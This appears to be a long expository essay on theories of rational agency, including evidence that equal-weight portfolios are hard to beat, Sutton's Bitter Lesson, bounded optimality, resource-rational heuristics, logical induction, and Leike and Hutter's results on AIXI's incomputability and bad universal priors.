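| Dataset | Optimised with hindsight | Equal division | Optimised on past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.079 |
| International stock indexes | 0.209 | 0.128 | −0.072 |
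| US portfolios by size and value, with four factors | 0.536 | 0.175 | −0.003 |

The formula correctly gave the size of the potential gain, but investors couldn't achieve that gain with the data they had. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division across the datasets on any of the three measures.

DeMiguel and colleagues explained the failure with two assets that each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and that move almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.99. The optimal portfolio holds half of each. If an investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula assigns 635% of the money to it and −535% to the other. Since the assets are nearly identical, buying one and betting against the other looks like an almost riskless way to earn the extra 1%. The weights were far more extreme with real data. In the industry dataset,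 weights on individual assets ranged from −3,797,409% to +969,094%.

The better optimising models also discarded information. Models that ignored expected returns and used only the covariances produced much more reasonable portfolios. Those that also forbade short positions gave some of the best results, though they still did not consistently beat equal division.

DeMiguel and colleagues then calculated how much data Markowitz's method would need to win. With values typical of the US stock market, it needs about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 months for 50, although investors usually have 60 or 120. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reached nearly the same figures from a formula. Let η be the number of assets divided by the number of months of data, and *S* the best Sharpe ratio possible. When both numbers are large, the share of *S* that the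 estimated portfolio achieves is about

$$
\sqrt{\frac{1-\eta}{1+\eta/S^2}}
$$

For 25 assets, 120 months and a typical monthly *S* of 0.144, this comes to 27%. If equal division achieves 85% of the best ratio, as Yuan and Zhou assume, the optimiser needs more than 3,205 months to overtake it.

Gigerenzer popularised the result for 50 assets by saying that investors would have to wait about five hundred years for optimisation to beat equal division, and that waiting would help only if the same stocks still existed. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes this passage but finds the research behind it less clear-cut. DeMiguel and colleagues used equal division as a benchmark and didn't recommend it as a strategy. They expected optimisation to win with few assets, long records and a large gap between the best portfolio and the equal one. In their dataset with three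 assets, several optimising models earned more after adjusting for risk, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

Later studies were more favourable to optimisation. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, attributed the earlier result largely to a research design that focused on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme trading. They found that optimisation often beat equal division but that trading costs could remove the advantage, so they developed methods that trade less. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the 2009 study with data up to 2023. More models than before beat equal division on particular datasets, but none beat it on all of them. Markowitz's unadjusted method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for equal division on a dataset of 24 assets, but only 0.06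 against 0.22 on the industry dataset. An investor who didn't know in advance which kind of market they faced would still have had a reason to divide equally.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, looked for a way to tell these cases apart when combining forecasts from several models. Equal weights give the lowest variance exactly when every row of the covariance matrix of the forecast errors has the same sum, which means, roughly, that no forecast adds more to the total risk than any other. Their method mixes equal and optimised weights, and uses a second batch of data to set the proportions. When they forecast US stock returns one month ahead, the mixture did better than the historical average, while equal weights alone and optimised weights alone did worse. The mixture relied almost entirely on equal weights at short horizons and gave the optimised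 weights more influence at longer ones. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the optimised weights did best.

The portfolio evidence therefore suggests that equal division is hard to beat when an agent must estimate many quantities from little data, but that its advantage shrinks as data accumulate or estimators improve.

### Does rationality have a simple theory?

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an essay about agents that are part of their environment, disputes one possible defense of the formula, that good heuristics succeed by approximating it. One could define ideal chess as consulting every possible player and weighting their advice by past performance. A strong player would often choose the same moves without following even a rough version of that procedure. Similarly, a practical program is only one of the many that Solomonoff's predictor averages over, and it does none of the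 averaging.

Another commenter replied that chess programs do get good results by searching part of the game tree and estimating the value of the positions they reach. The critic answered that mathematicians can write π as many different infinite sums. After three terms, Leibniz's sum gives 3.47, while John Machin's gives 3.1416. Both approach the same ideal, so the ideal can't explain why one is so much more accurate at that point. Designers therefore need some other theory to choose between approximations, though the ideal is still useful for defining what to approximate.

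Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted more broadly that a simple equation could define intelligence. In September 2018, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness, according to *Something like realism about rationality* on Issa Rice's wiki. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation. Fitness is just as useful a concept, but no simple equation gives the fitness of a particular animal, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like fitness, since both human brains and neural networks are messy. He later added that perfect rationality might make no more sense than perfect fitness, which would presumably mean having infinitely many descendants.

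Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, replied that biologists do study fitness with mathematical models. She compared a particular mind to the coastline of Africa. Nobody expects a simple equation for that coastline, but a fairly simple theory of planets could describe which coastlines are possible and which are likely. A theory of intelligence would likewise describe the range of possible minds rather than any one mind.

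Someone objected that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. For example, the obvious way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, and faster methods are much harder to describe. Kosoy answered that even if the best algorithms for intelligence grew ever more complicated, mathematicians might still prove how performance depends on program length and computing time. There could then be a simple theory of what minds can do even if working minds are very complicated, which is compatible with much of what Minsky believed. Ngo has since moved towards Kosoy's side, writing in a 2025 comment on *Agent foundations not really math not really science* that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. Another commenter there still doubted that agency would turn out as neat as computation, which may be unusually tidy.

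### The Bitter Lesson

The most influential objection to building agents from many rules comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that 70 years of AI research showed that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the end. In his account, researchers build in what they know about a task, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and someone overtakes them with search or learning on a larger scale. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

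Deep Blue fits Sutton's lesson only partly. It relied on massive search, but its designers also gave it some 8,000 features for evaluating positions. The methods Sutton says won out, search and learning, didn't come from AIXI, so his argument counts against hand-built knowledge but doesn't show that engineers should start from an optimal formula.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had long criticised AI research on simplified worlds, answered Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed the neural networks that succeeded in vision. Convolutional networks, the leading kind at the time, have a structure that helps them recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. People also had to collect and label huge sets of training images. Brooks concluded that researchers had moved human ingenuity to another part of the work instead of removing it. He added that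 computing power was no longer growing as reliably, and that its energy use mattered.

Later experiments weakened his example. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks, to recognise pictures. The transformers did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. People still had to design the transformer and gather the images, but they no longer needed to build in the specific knowledge that Brooks mentioned.

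This is the trade-off between bias and variance again. Built-in assumptions help when data are scarce but hurt when data are plentiful. More computing power can produce more data in some fields, such as chess, where a program can play millions of games against itself, but it cannot produce another thousand months of real stock returns. Sutton's lesson is therefore strongest where examples are easy to generate, and Gigerenzer's where they are rare or the world changes before enough of them accumulate.

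Sutton's objection also applies only to heuristics that people write, not to those that a network learns, such as a quick estimate of a chess position. The chess program Stockfish long relied on a hand-written evaluation. Its programmers added a small neural network in 2020 and had removed the hand-written evaluation by 2024. Stockfish still uses many hand-written rules to decide which moves to search, but its developers keep a change only if it does well in thousands of test games.

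Sutton himself called the contents of minds "irredeemably complex". He agreed with Minsky that no short formula would capture them, but he wanted machines to discover that complexity for themselves. Handwritten rules still have one advantage, because a person can add a rule after a single accident, whereas a system that learns from experience may need to see many.

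## A third position: the best program a limited machine can run

The formula and the rules are rival answers to how an agent should choose its actions. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging programs instead. A designer never picks an agent's actions directly. The designer picks a program, and the actions follow when a machine runs it, some of them too late to be useful. So the designer should look for the program that does best on the machine available. In symbols,

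$$
l_{\text{opt}} := \arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E})
$$

Here *M* is the machine, 𝓛<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a class of environments, each with a probability. *V* is the average score when *M* runs program *l* in an environment drawn from **E**. A program with the highest average score is boundedly optimal.

Chess shows the difference from the older standard. A program that searches the whole game tree will lose on time long before it finds the best move, and no program can play perfectly under tournament rules. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of them must have the best expected score against a given set of opponents, so some program always meets the standard of bounded optimality.

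### Calculating whether to calculate

Russell and Subramanian move the optimisation out of the agent. The designer, or a learning process, compares programs in advance, and the agent runs the one with the highest average score. That program may include a quick check on whether to think longer, but only if the check raises its score. This avoids the regress that arises when the agent itself must work out, before each decision, how much thinking the decision deserves, which is roughly what the statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1971. That calculation takes time too, often more than the original problem, so the agent would first need to calculate whether to do it, and so on without end.

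In the two-door game, for example, the reward of 1 is behind the left door with probability 0.8, and looking first shows which door has the reward but subtracts *c* from the agent's score. Suppose now that *c* varies uniformly between 0 and 0.4 from game to game, and the agent can see its value.

- "Always look first" gets the reward every time and pays 0.2 on average, so it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.80.
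- Exact calculation compares 1 − *c* with 0.8 and looks only when *c* is below 0.2. That happens in half the games, where the cost averages 0.1 and the agent earns 0.9. In the other half it opens the left door and earns 0.8. The average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85.

Exact calculation therefore raises the average score by 0.05 per game. If the calculation itself lowers the score by *k*, the agent averages 0.85 − *k*, and the heuristic does better when *k* is more than 0.05. It would be better to calculate only in the games where the answer differs from "look", but the agent can't identify those games without finding out whether *c* is above 0.2, which is what the calculation determines. The designer doesn't need to identify them, because the designer compares average scores over the whole class of games.

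The designer can also do the calculation once and store the result. A program that compares *c* with the stored number 0.2, with a deduction of 0.01 per game for the comparison, earns 0.84. It makes the same choices as the formula without evaluating it.

Russell and Subramanian proved similar results for agents that choose among ready-made decision rules, each with a known running time and quality. If each second of running time reduces a program's value by a fixed amount, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after that reduction. If there is a known deadline, it is the best rule that finishes before it. Suppose instead that the deadline is unknown and equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds, and that three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The highest-quality rule alone finishes in time in 30% of cases, so its expected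 value is 0.21. Running the weakest rule and then the middle one has an expected value of 0.25, the most that any sequence of these rules can achieve.

Russell and Subramanian tried this on a simulated mail sorter that must read each postcode before the next letter arrives. It could choose from 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate. At the best arrival rate, six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew when arrival times became less predictable. They concluded that a limited agent should probably have "a variety of default behaviours of graded sophistication". Minsky had reached much the same view by reflecting on minds, whereas they derived it from an optimisation. However, the simulation assumed a convenient curve for accuracy against time and treated every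 letter as a separate problem, while most agents face decisions that affect later ones.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have used the same idea to explain why people rely on the heuristics they do. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, defined the best heuristic for a given brain and situation as

$$
h^{*} := \arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result of } h)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost of running } h\big]\Big)
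$$

*H* is the set of heuristics the brain can carry out, and *u* is the value of the resulting decision. The cost covers the time and attention the person can't spend on something else. The researcher states the problem, lists the basic mental operations with their costs, derives the best procedure and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

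Satisficing, Simon's rule of taking the first good enough option, can be derived by this method. Suppose that an option is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, and that each examination subtracts 0.02 from the final payoff. If the best option so far is worth *a*, examining another improves on it by (1 − *a*)²/2 on average. This equals 0.02 when *a* is 0.8, so the person should accept the first option worth at least 0.8. If each examination subtracts 0.08, the threshold falls to 0.6. The size of the subtraction therefore determines this threshold, the aspiration level, which Simon's rule left open. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adaptive aspiration level is boundedly optimal in certain problems of this kind.

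The evidence that people think this way is mixed. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* used a chess engine to estimate how much players stood to gain from thinking about a move, and found that the time they took reflected both this benefit and the drawback of using up the clock. But in simple perceptual tasks, Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence than is optimal under the model. They think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The approach also risks circularity, because a researcher who may keep revising the assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes can make many different heuristics look optimal. Engineers have less of this problem because they can measure how long a program takes.

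### The cost of finding the best program

A program is boundedly optimal for a particular machine and class of environments, and changing either can change which program is best. If exact calculation lowers the score by 0.08 in the two-door game, "always look first" beats it. On a machine twice as fast, the penalty for calculating falls to 0.04 and exact calculation wins. If the penalty for looking varies between 0 and 0.8 instead, "always look first" scores only 0.60, and the better simple rule is to open the left door at once for 0.80. A designer who is wrong about the environments may therefore choose the wrong program.

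Even with the right class, someone has to find the program. Lieder and Griffiths say that people needn't solve this problem themselves because evolution, learning and development have mostly solved it. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, replied that this only shifts the difficulty to those processes. They considered the task of finding a decision procedure that performs well enough on average over a given set of situations without taking too many resources to run. They proved that this task is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding a good toolbox of the simple heuristics Gigerenzer studies is also NP-hard.

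By contrast, Rich and colleagues found that specifying a classical maximiser is easy. A short program can list every action, work out the value of each and pick the best, but it will take far too long to run. AIXI is an extreme case, since its definition fits on one line and no computer can run it. The result still applies to evolution, even though evolution is random and has no goal, because randomised search faces the same limits.

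The proof concerns the worst case, and Rich and colleagues suggest that real-world cases may be easier. A designer also has to run the search only once. If finding the 0.2 threshold used up 50 units of payoff, the designer would recover them after 1,250 games, because the program that stores the threshold earns 0.04 more per game than "always look first". But this defence works only when the search is feasible, and a hard enough search could take longer than any agent's lifetime.

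Wyeth doubts that the study of best programs will produce many general principles. The best program for one computer may not run on another with a different operating system, and he sees no reason to expect the best agents for different kinds of machine to have much in common. Bounded optimality would then fail his test of robustness, which Solomonoff induction passes. On this view, bounded optimality is a sound description of what engineers want but is little help in achieving it.

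Russell and Subramanian anticipated part of this objection. They thought the strict definition might be too strong to allow many interesting general results, so they also proposed a looser one, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, in all sufficiently complex environments, its worst-case score on a machine *k* times faster is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine. The factor *k* must stay the same however complex the environment becomes. Computer scientists ignore constant factors in the same way when they compare sorting algorithms.

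With this slack, they could build a single program that works for any deadline. This program runs the best program for a deadline of one unit of time, then the best for two units, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose a specialised program would have finished at time *T*. The sequence contains a program built for a deadline between *T* and 2*T*, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4*T* in total. A machine four times faster will therefore have an answer at least as good by time *T*. This is a general principle of the kind Wyeth asks for, and it doesn't depend on the details of the machine. But it assumes that someone can supply the best program for each fixed deadline, which is most of the difficulty.

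The best program may also have to keep changing. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, studied agents that are always smaller than the world that contains them. They scored an agent on how well it keeps producing behaviour that is complex but predictable from its own experience. On this measure, an agent of any finite size does worse if it stops learning. The result depends on an unusual objective, and an agent with a narrow, stable task could still do well with a fixed rule. But the result suggests that a designer facing a large and varied world should look for a good way of learning rather than a finished set of heuristics.

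### Guarantees for limited reasoners that learn

Some researchers have therefore asked what a limited reasoner is guaranteed to learn if nobody finds the best program for it in advance. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner that hasn't computed the digit should give this a probability of about 10%.

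*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.1 is a price of 10 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

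This condition implies, among other things, that the price of each statement must eventually settle down. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time, without limit. Logical inductors also learn to give a probability of about 10% to claims that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided that no quick method predicts the digits better. In the limit, their beliefs are at least as good as those of Solomonoff's predictor, up to a constant factor.

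Unlike that predictor, a logical inductor can run on a computer. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that combines more and more traders each day, giving less weight to those later in the list, and then sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. But they called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on. They also proved that no computable rule can give, for every provable statement, the time a logical inductor will take to become nearly sure of it. Such a rule would let a computer determine which statements are provable, which is impossible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of the computation it needs.

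*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends this approach from beliefs to choices. Its agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. The agent considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict the reward for choosing it. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may continue to reject that hypothesis only if the total rewards from those tests fall further and further below the predicted total.

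An auction among hypotheses can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small regular allowance, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another chance. Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure 0.6 or bet on a new, very distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the bet will lose about 0.4 per test on average and run out of money, while one that promises 0.6 from the sure option will break even. The agent therefore learns to take the 0.6 without computing the digit, which standard decision theory would require it to do.

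Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if a fast enough program can identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, the agent will average at least that much in the long run. The same holds for options whose rewards look random to any program with the agent's computing power. The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it judges, but the extra factor can grow as slowly as the designer likes.

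In the two-door game, an agent of this kind that treats each complete plan as one option would eventually earn at least 0.85 on average. But the theorem puts no limit on how many games the agent may play badly before then. The theory also limits computing time without deducting anything from the reward for the time used, so we can't use it to decide when calculation stops being worth 0.05. And it covers only the present round's reward, so if looking and opening a door were separate rounds, the agent would have no reason to give up reward for a look.

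Oesterheld and colleagues wrote that a theory of how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem "cannot exist". Comparing their work with Russell and Subramanian's, they said that boundedly optimal programs perform well from the start but are generally hard to design, while the auction gives a general recipe for agents that behave sensibly only in the limit. They left open whether their theory could help build better working systems.

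## Three limits of the formula: computation, the choice of prior, and its place in the world

The auction agent that Oesterheld and colleagues designed can run on a computer, but it may choose badly for a long time before it becomes sensible. AIXI chooses optimally from the first move, as judged by its own prior, but no computer can run it. Its supporters hope that practical programs can approximate it more and more closely. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, examined how far mathematics justifies that hope.

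### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter sorted versions of AIXI by how hard they are to compute. A function is computable if some program prints the right answer and stops. It is limit computable if some program prints a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. For example, a computer can guess whether a program ever halts by printing "no", running the program, and changing the guess to "yes" if it halts. Ordinary computers can't approximate harder functions even in this way. Leike and Hutter argued that an ideal harder to compute than this would be useless for guiding practical research.

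No version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine defines its prior. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then someone could write an environment that runs this program, gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives the maximum reward forever once the agent deviates. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some positive weight *w*. As AIXI acts in this environment and receives no reward, the value it expects from continuing falls below *w*. But the environment still fits everything AIXI has seen, so deviating is worth at least *w*. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

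AIXI isn't limit computable either, for two reasons. The first is that two actions can have exactly the same value. A program can calculate their values more and more precisely, and its answer about which is larger will eventually settle if they differ, but it may keep switching forever if they are equal. The second is that Hutter's original definition of AIXI for a life with no fixed end counts only the rewards in futures that never stop. An agent that follows this definition would choose an action that gives a reward of 0.01 and lets the world continue without further rewards over one that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world.

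Leike and Hutter avoided both problems by counting every reward the agent receives, even if the world later ends, and by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable, which means an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the agent's action. But nobody can calculate in general how long the guesses take to settle, so a robot that must act now has to rely on a guess of unknown quality.

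### Planning when the laws are known

This incomputability comes from the universal prior, not from planning. Leike and Hutter showed that if an agent knows its environment's laws and those laws are computable, an ordinary program can find a nearly optimal policy, because discounting makes the distant future unimportant. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after the 44th step make up less than 1% of the possible total, so the program can ignore them. The calculation can still be too long to finish. With two actions and two observations at each step, a tree of 44 steps has about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> branches.

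Cleverer methods can often avoid searching the whole tree, but probably not always. When an agent sees the full state, algorithms can find the best policy in time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. In a POMDP with a fixed number of steps, even determining whether some policy earns more than a given amount is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe no method solves all such problems in a reasonable time. Leike and Hutter note that the result holds even if the agent's actions never change the hidden state, as when the agent in the tiger game only listens.

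Without a limit on the number of steps, the exact problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every POMDP. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks explain in their survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that this is true even for an agent that observes nothing and only chooses a list of actions. They also say that finding near-optimal policies for discounted rewards is undecidable. Leike and Hutter's result contradicts this second claim and is correct, since a program that ignores rewards after a late enough step will always find a policy within the chosen margin.

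A designer who knows every law of an environment may therefore still need heuristics. But these results concern the worst case, and some POMDPs are easy to solve. Kaelbling and colleagues, for example, solved the tiger game exactly.

### Simple predictors cannot be fully general

Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, and Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no simple computable predictor is nearly as general. He considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next symbol, with unlimited time, memory and data. He counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it.

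For any predictor *p*, one can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s on which it is always wrong, by making each symbol the opposite of what *p* predicts from the symbols before it. For example, if *p* first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

A program that writes this sequence, ω, needs only a copy of *p* and a short instruction to reverse each prediction. If the instruction takes *c* bits, the complexity of ω is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *K*(*p*) is the length of the shortest program for *p*. Now suppose that *p* can learn every sequence of complexity *n* or less. It can't learn ω, so the complexity of ω must be greater than *n*. Therefore

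$$
n\;<\;K(\omega)\;\le\;K(p)+c
$$

A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must itself contain about *n* bits. Random guesses don't help, because one can always build a sequence from the symbols the predictor is less likely to guess, and on that sequence it does no better than a coin toss. Legg also showed that little more than *n* bits is enough. A predictor can run all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and follow one that agrees with the sequence so far, provided it stores the number of these programs that go on printing forever, which takes about *n* bits.

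The theorem also limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. Suppose they could prove, for some large *n*, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity *n*. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one, and print the predictor. The program would need only some fixed code and the number *n*, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. The predictor would then have a description much shorter than *n* bits, which the theorem rules out. So in any consistent system of axioms, there is a level of complexity beyond which powerful predictors exist but nobody can prove that any particular one works. Legg estimated this level at around 1,000 bits. He concluded that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental, and that this also applies to agents, since they have to predict their rewards.

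Legg's theorem restricts only how much information a predictor contains, not where it comes from, so it is not an argument for writing many rules by hand. A training program of a few thousand lines can turn a huge collection of text into a network with billions of parameters. Most of the network's complexity then comes from the text, which is consistent with Sutton's view.

The sequences that require complex predictors are also very unusual. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to compute, with some exceptions allowed near the start. After seeing *n* symbols, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps and predicts with the first one that matches those symbols. Legg described the sequences that need complex predictors as practically impossible to compute, but his short predictor is just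 as impractical, since after 40 symbols it may need about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> steps to predict the next one. Real agents need complicated machinery mainly because they have little time and data, and Legg's proof assumes unlimited amounts of both.

### Priors that keep AIXI from learning

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to choose the universal machine that defines AIXI's prior. Solomonoff's predictor works with almost any choice, but Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI does not.

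Their first example, the indifference prior, makes AIXI's choices meaningless. In the simplest case, the agent acts only once, by opening the left or the right door. Leike and Hutter take an ordinary universal machine and add one bit to the front of every program. If the bit is 0, the program runs normally. If it is 1, the machine swaps left and right first. Every program then has a twin of the same length with the doors swapped, so both doors have the same expected reward. For an agent that acts *m* times, *m* extra bits specify which of its actions to swap, and every policy is equally good. Leike and Hutter admitted that this machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer. The trick also fails if the agent acts more than *m* times.

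The dogmatic prior is more troubling because it can make AIXI follow almost any policy, including a very bad one. Let π be a computable policy and ξ an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Leike and Hutter define a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They then define a new prior that mixes the two:

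$$
\xi' := \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi
$$

This is still a universal prior, because it gives every computable environment some weight. But ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.05, the agent remains about 95% sure that any departure from π will be punished forever. If rewards are scaled so that the most it can ever earn is 1, it expects to earn at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, by departing. So whenever it expects to earn more than 0.05 by following π, it follows π and never discovers that the punishment isn't real.

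For example, Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns a third of the possible reward. With a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI will keep earning only a third, although random guessing would earn half. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids this problem, because a threat to later rewards doesn't affect it.

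Allowing only natural universal machines would not necessarily exclude such priors. Suppose a machine counts as natural if it and an accepted reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. A dogmatic machine can pass this test. With ε = 0.05, it needs only five extra bits to simulate the reference machine. The program for the reverse simulation can also be short, because its length depends mostly on the lengths of the descriptions of π and the reference machine, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. The test also leaves open which reference machine to accept. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by averaging over machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable average exists.

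### Any set of rules can be a prior

If the agent's lifetime has a fixed end, Leike and Hutter's construction gives, for any policy, a universal prior under which AIXI's only optimal choice is to follow that policy for its whole life. A designer could therefore write a thousand rules by hand that together determine what a robot does, and correctly describe the robot as AIXI with an unusual prior.

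The construction also works for a single safety rule, such as "never open a door after only one sound" in the tiger game. If ν punishes only agents that break the rule and otherwise behaves like ξ, the agent will obey the rule as long as it expects to earn more than ε without breaking it, and will choose freely among the actions the rule permits.

This makes the difference between formulas and heuristics smaller than it appears. Maximising expected reward under a universal prior doesn't exclude any behaviour during a finite life, so the choice of prior has to determine behaviour, as rules do in other designs. But rewriting rules as a prior is not useful in itself, because the designer must already know the rules. Parpart, Jones and Love learned more by translating the take-the-best heuristic into a prior, because this placed it on a scale of priors and they could show that other priors on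 the scale predicted better.

The same results undermine the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which uses a universal prior to weight environments. AIXI gets the top score only if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. With other priors, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whatever its prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property when the environments include all computable ones. Suppose a rival did better than policy π in one environment and at least as well in all the others. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum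 reward forever to an agent that takes π's action and nothing to any other. The rival does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter concluded that no remaining optimality result for AIXI was both meaningful and independent of the choice of machine, and that AIXI was a relative theory of intelligence.

### Replies from exploration and experience

Leike and Hutter traced the problem to a lack of exploration, since AIXI may never test the alternatives to its own policy. One remedy is Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent that acts as an ordinary Bayesian agent most of the time but explores whenever it expects to learn enough. On average over time, its performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, whichever universal machine defines its prior. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable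 agent with a similar guarantee.

Another remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. An agent with the dogmatic prior above would pick an environment without the special punishment about once in 21 draws. It would eventually depart from π, and the first reward it received afterwards would refute its belief in the punishment. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the expected performance of Thompson sampling approaches that of the best policy. If the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes, the agent's average loss per step compared with the best policy also shrinks towards zero.

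Without that assumption, these guarantees are weaker than they sound because they compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. An agent caught in an inescapable trap can therefore still count as optimal. BayesExp must also take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Wyeth doesn't regard AIXI's reluctance to explore as a defect. He argues that an agent should not try an experiment it has good reason to think will ruin it, and that any choice of universal machine contains some knowledge about the world. He would give the agent a record of earlier interactions, which could also correct a dogmatic prior. If the record showed someone else departing from π and still receiving rewards, it would rule out ν. But it would not rule out a similar environment in which the punishments begin only after the record ends. Designers would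 have to rely on the prior giving such environments low weight, so the question of which machine is natural would remain.

### The objection to Occam's razor

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, questions the usual answer, which is to favour simple environments. They know of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also point out that people differ greatly in what they call simple, and suspect that superintelligent machines might too. They accept that simplicity matters when choosing between algorithms, because it can save computation. Simple models can also generalise better to new data, as the portfolio studies illustrated, but that isn't evidence that the world itself is simple.

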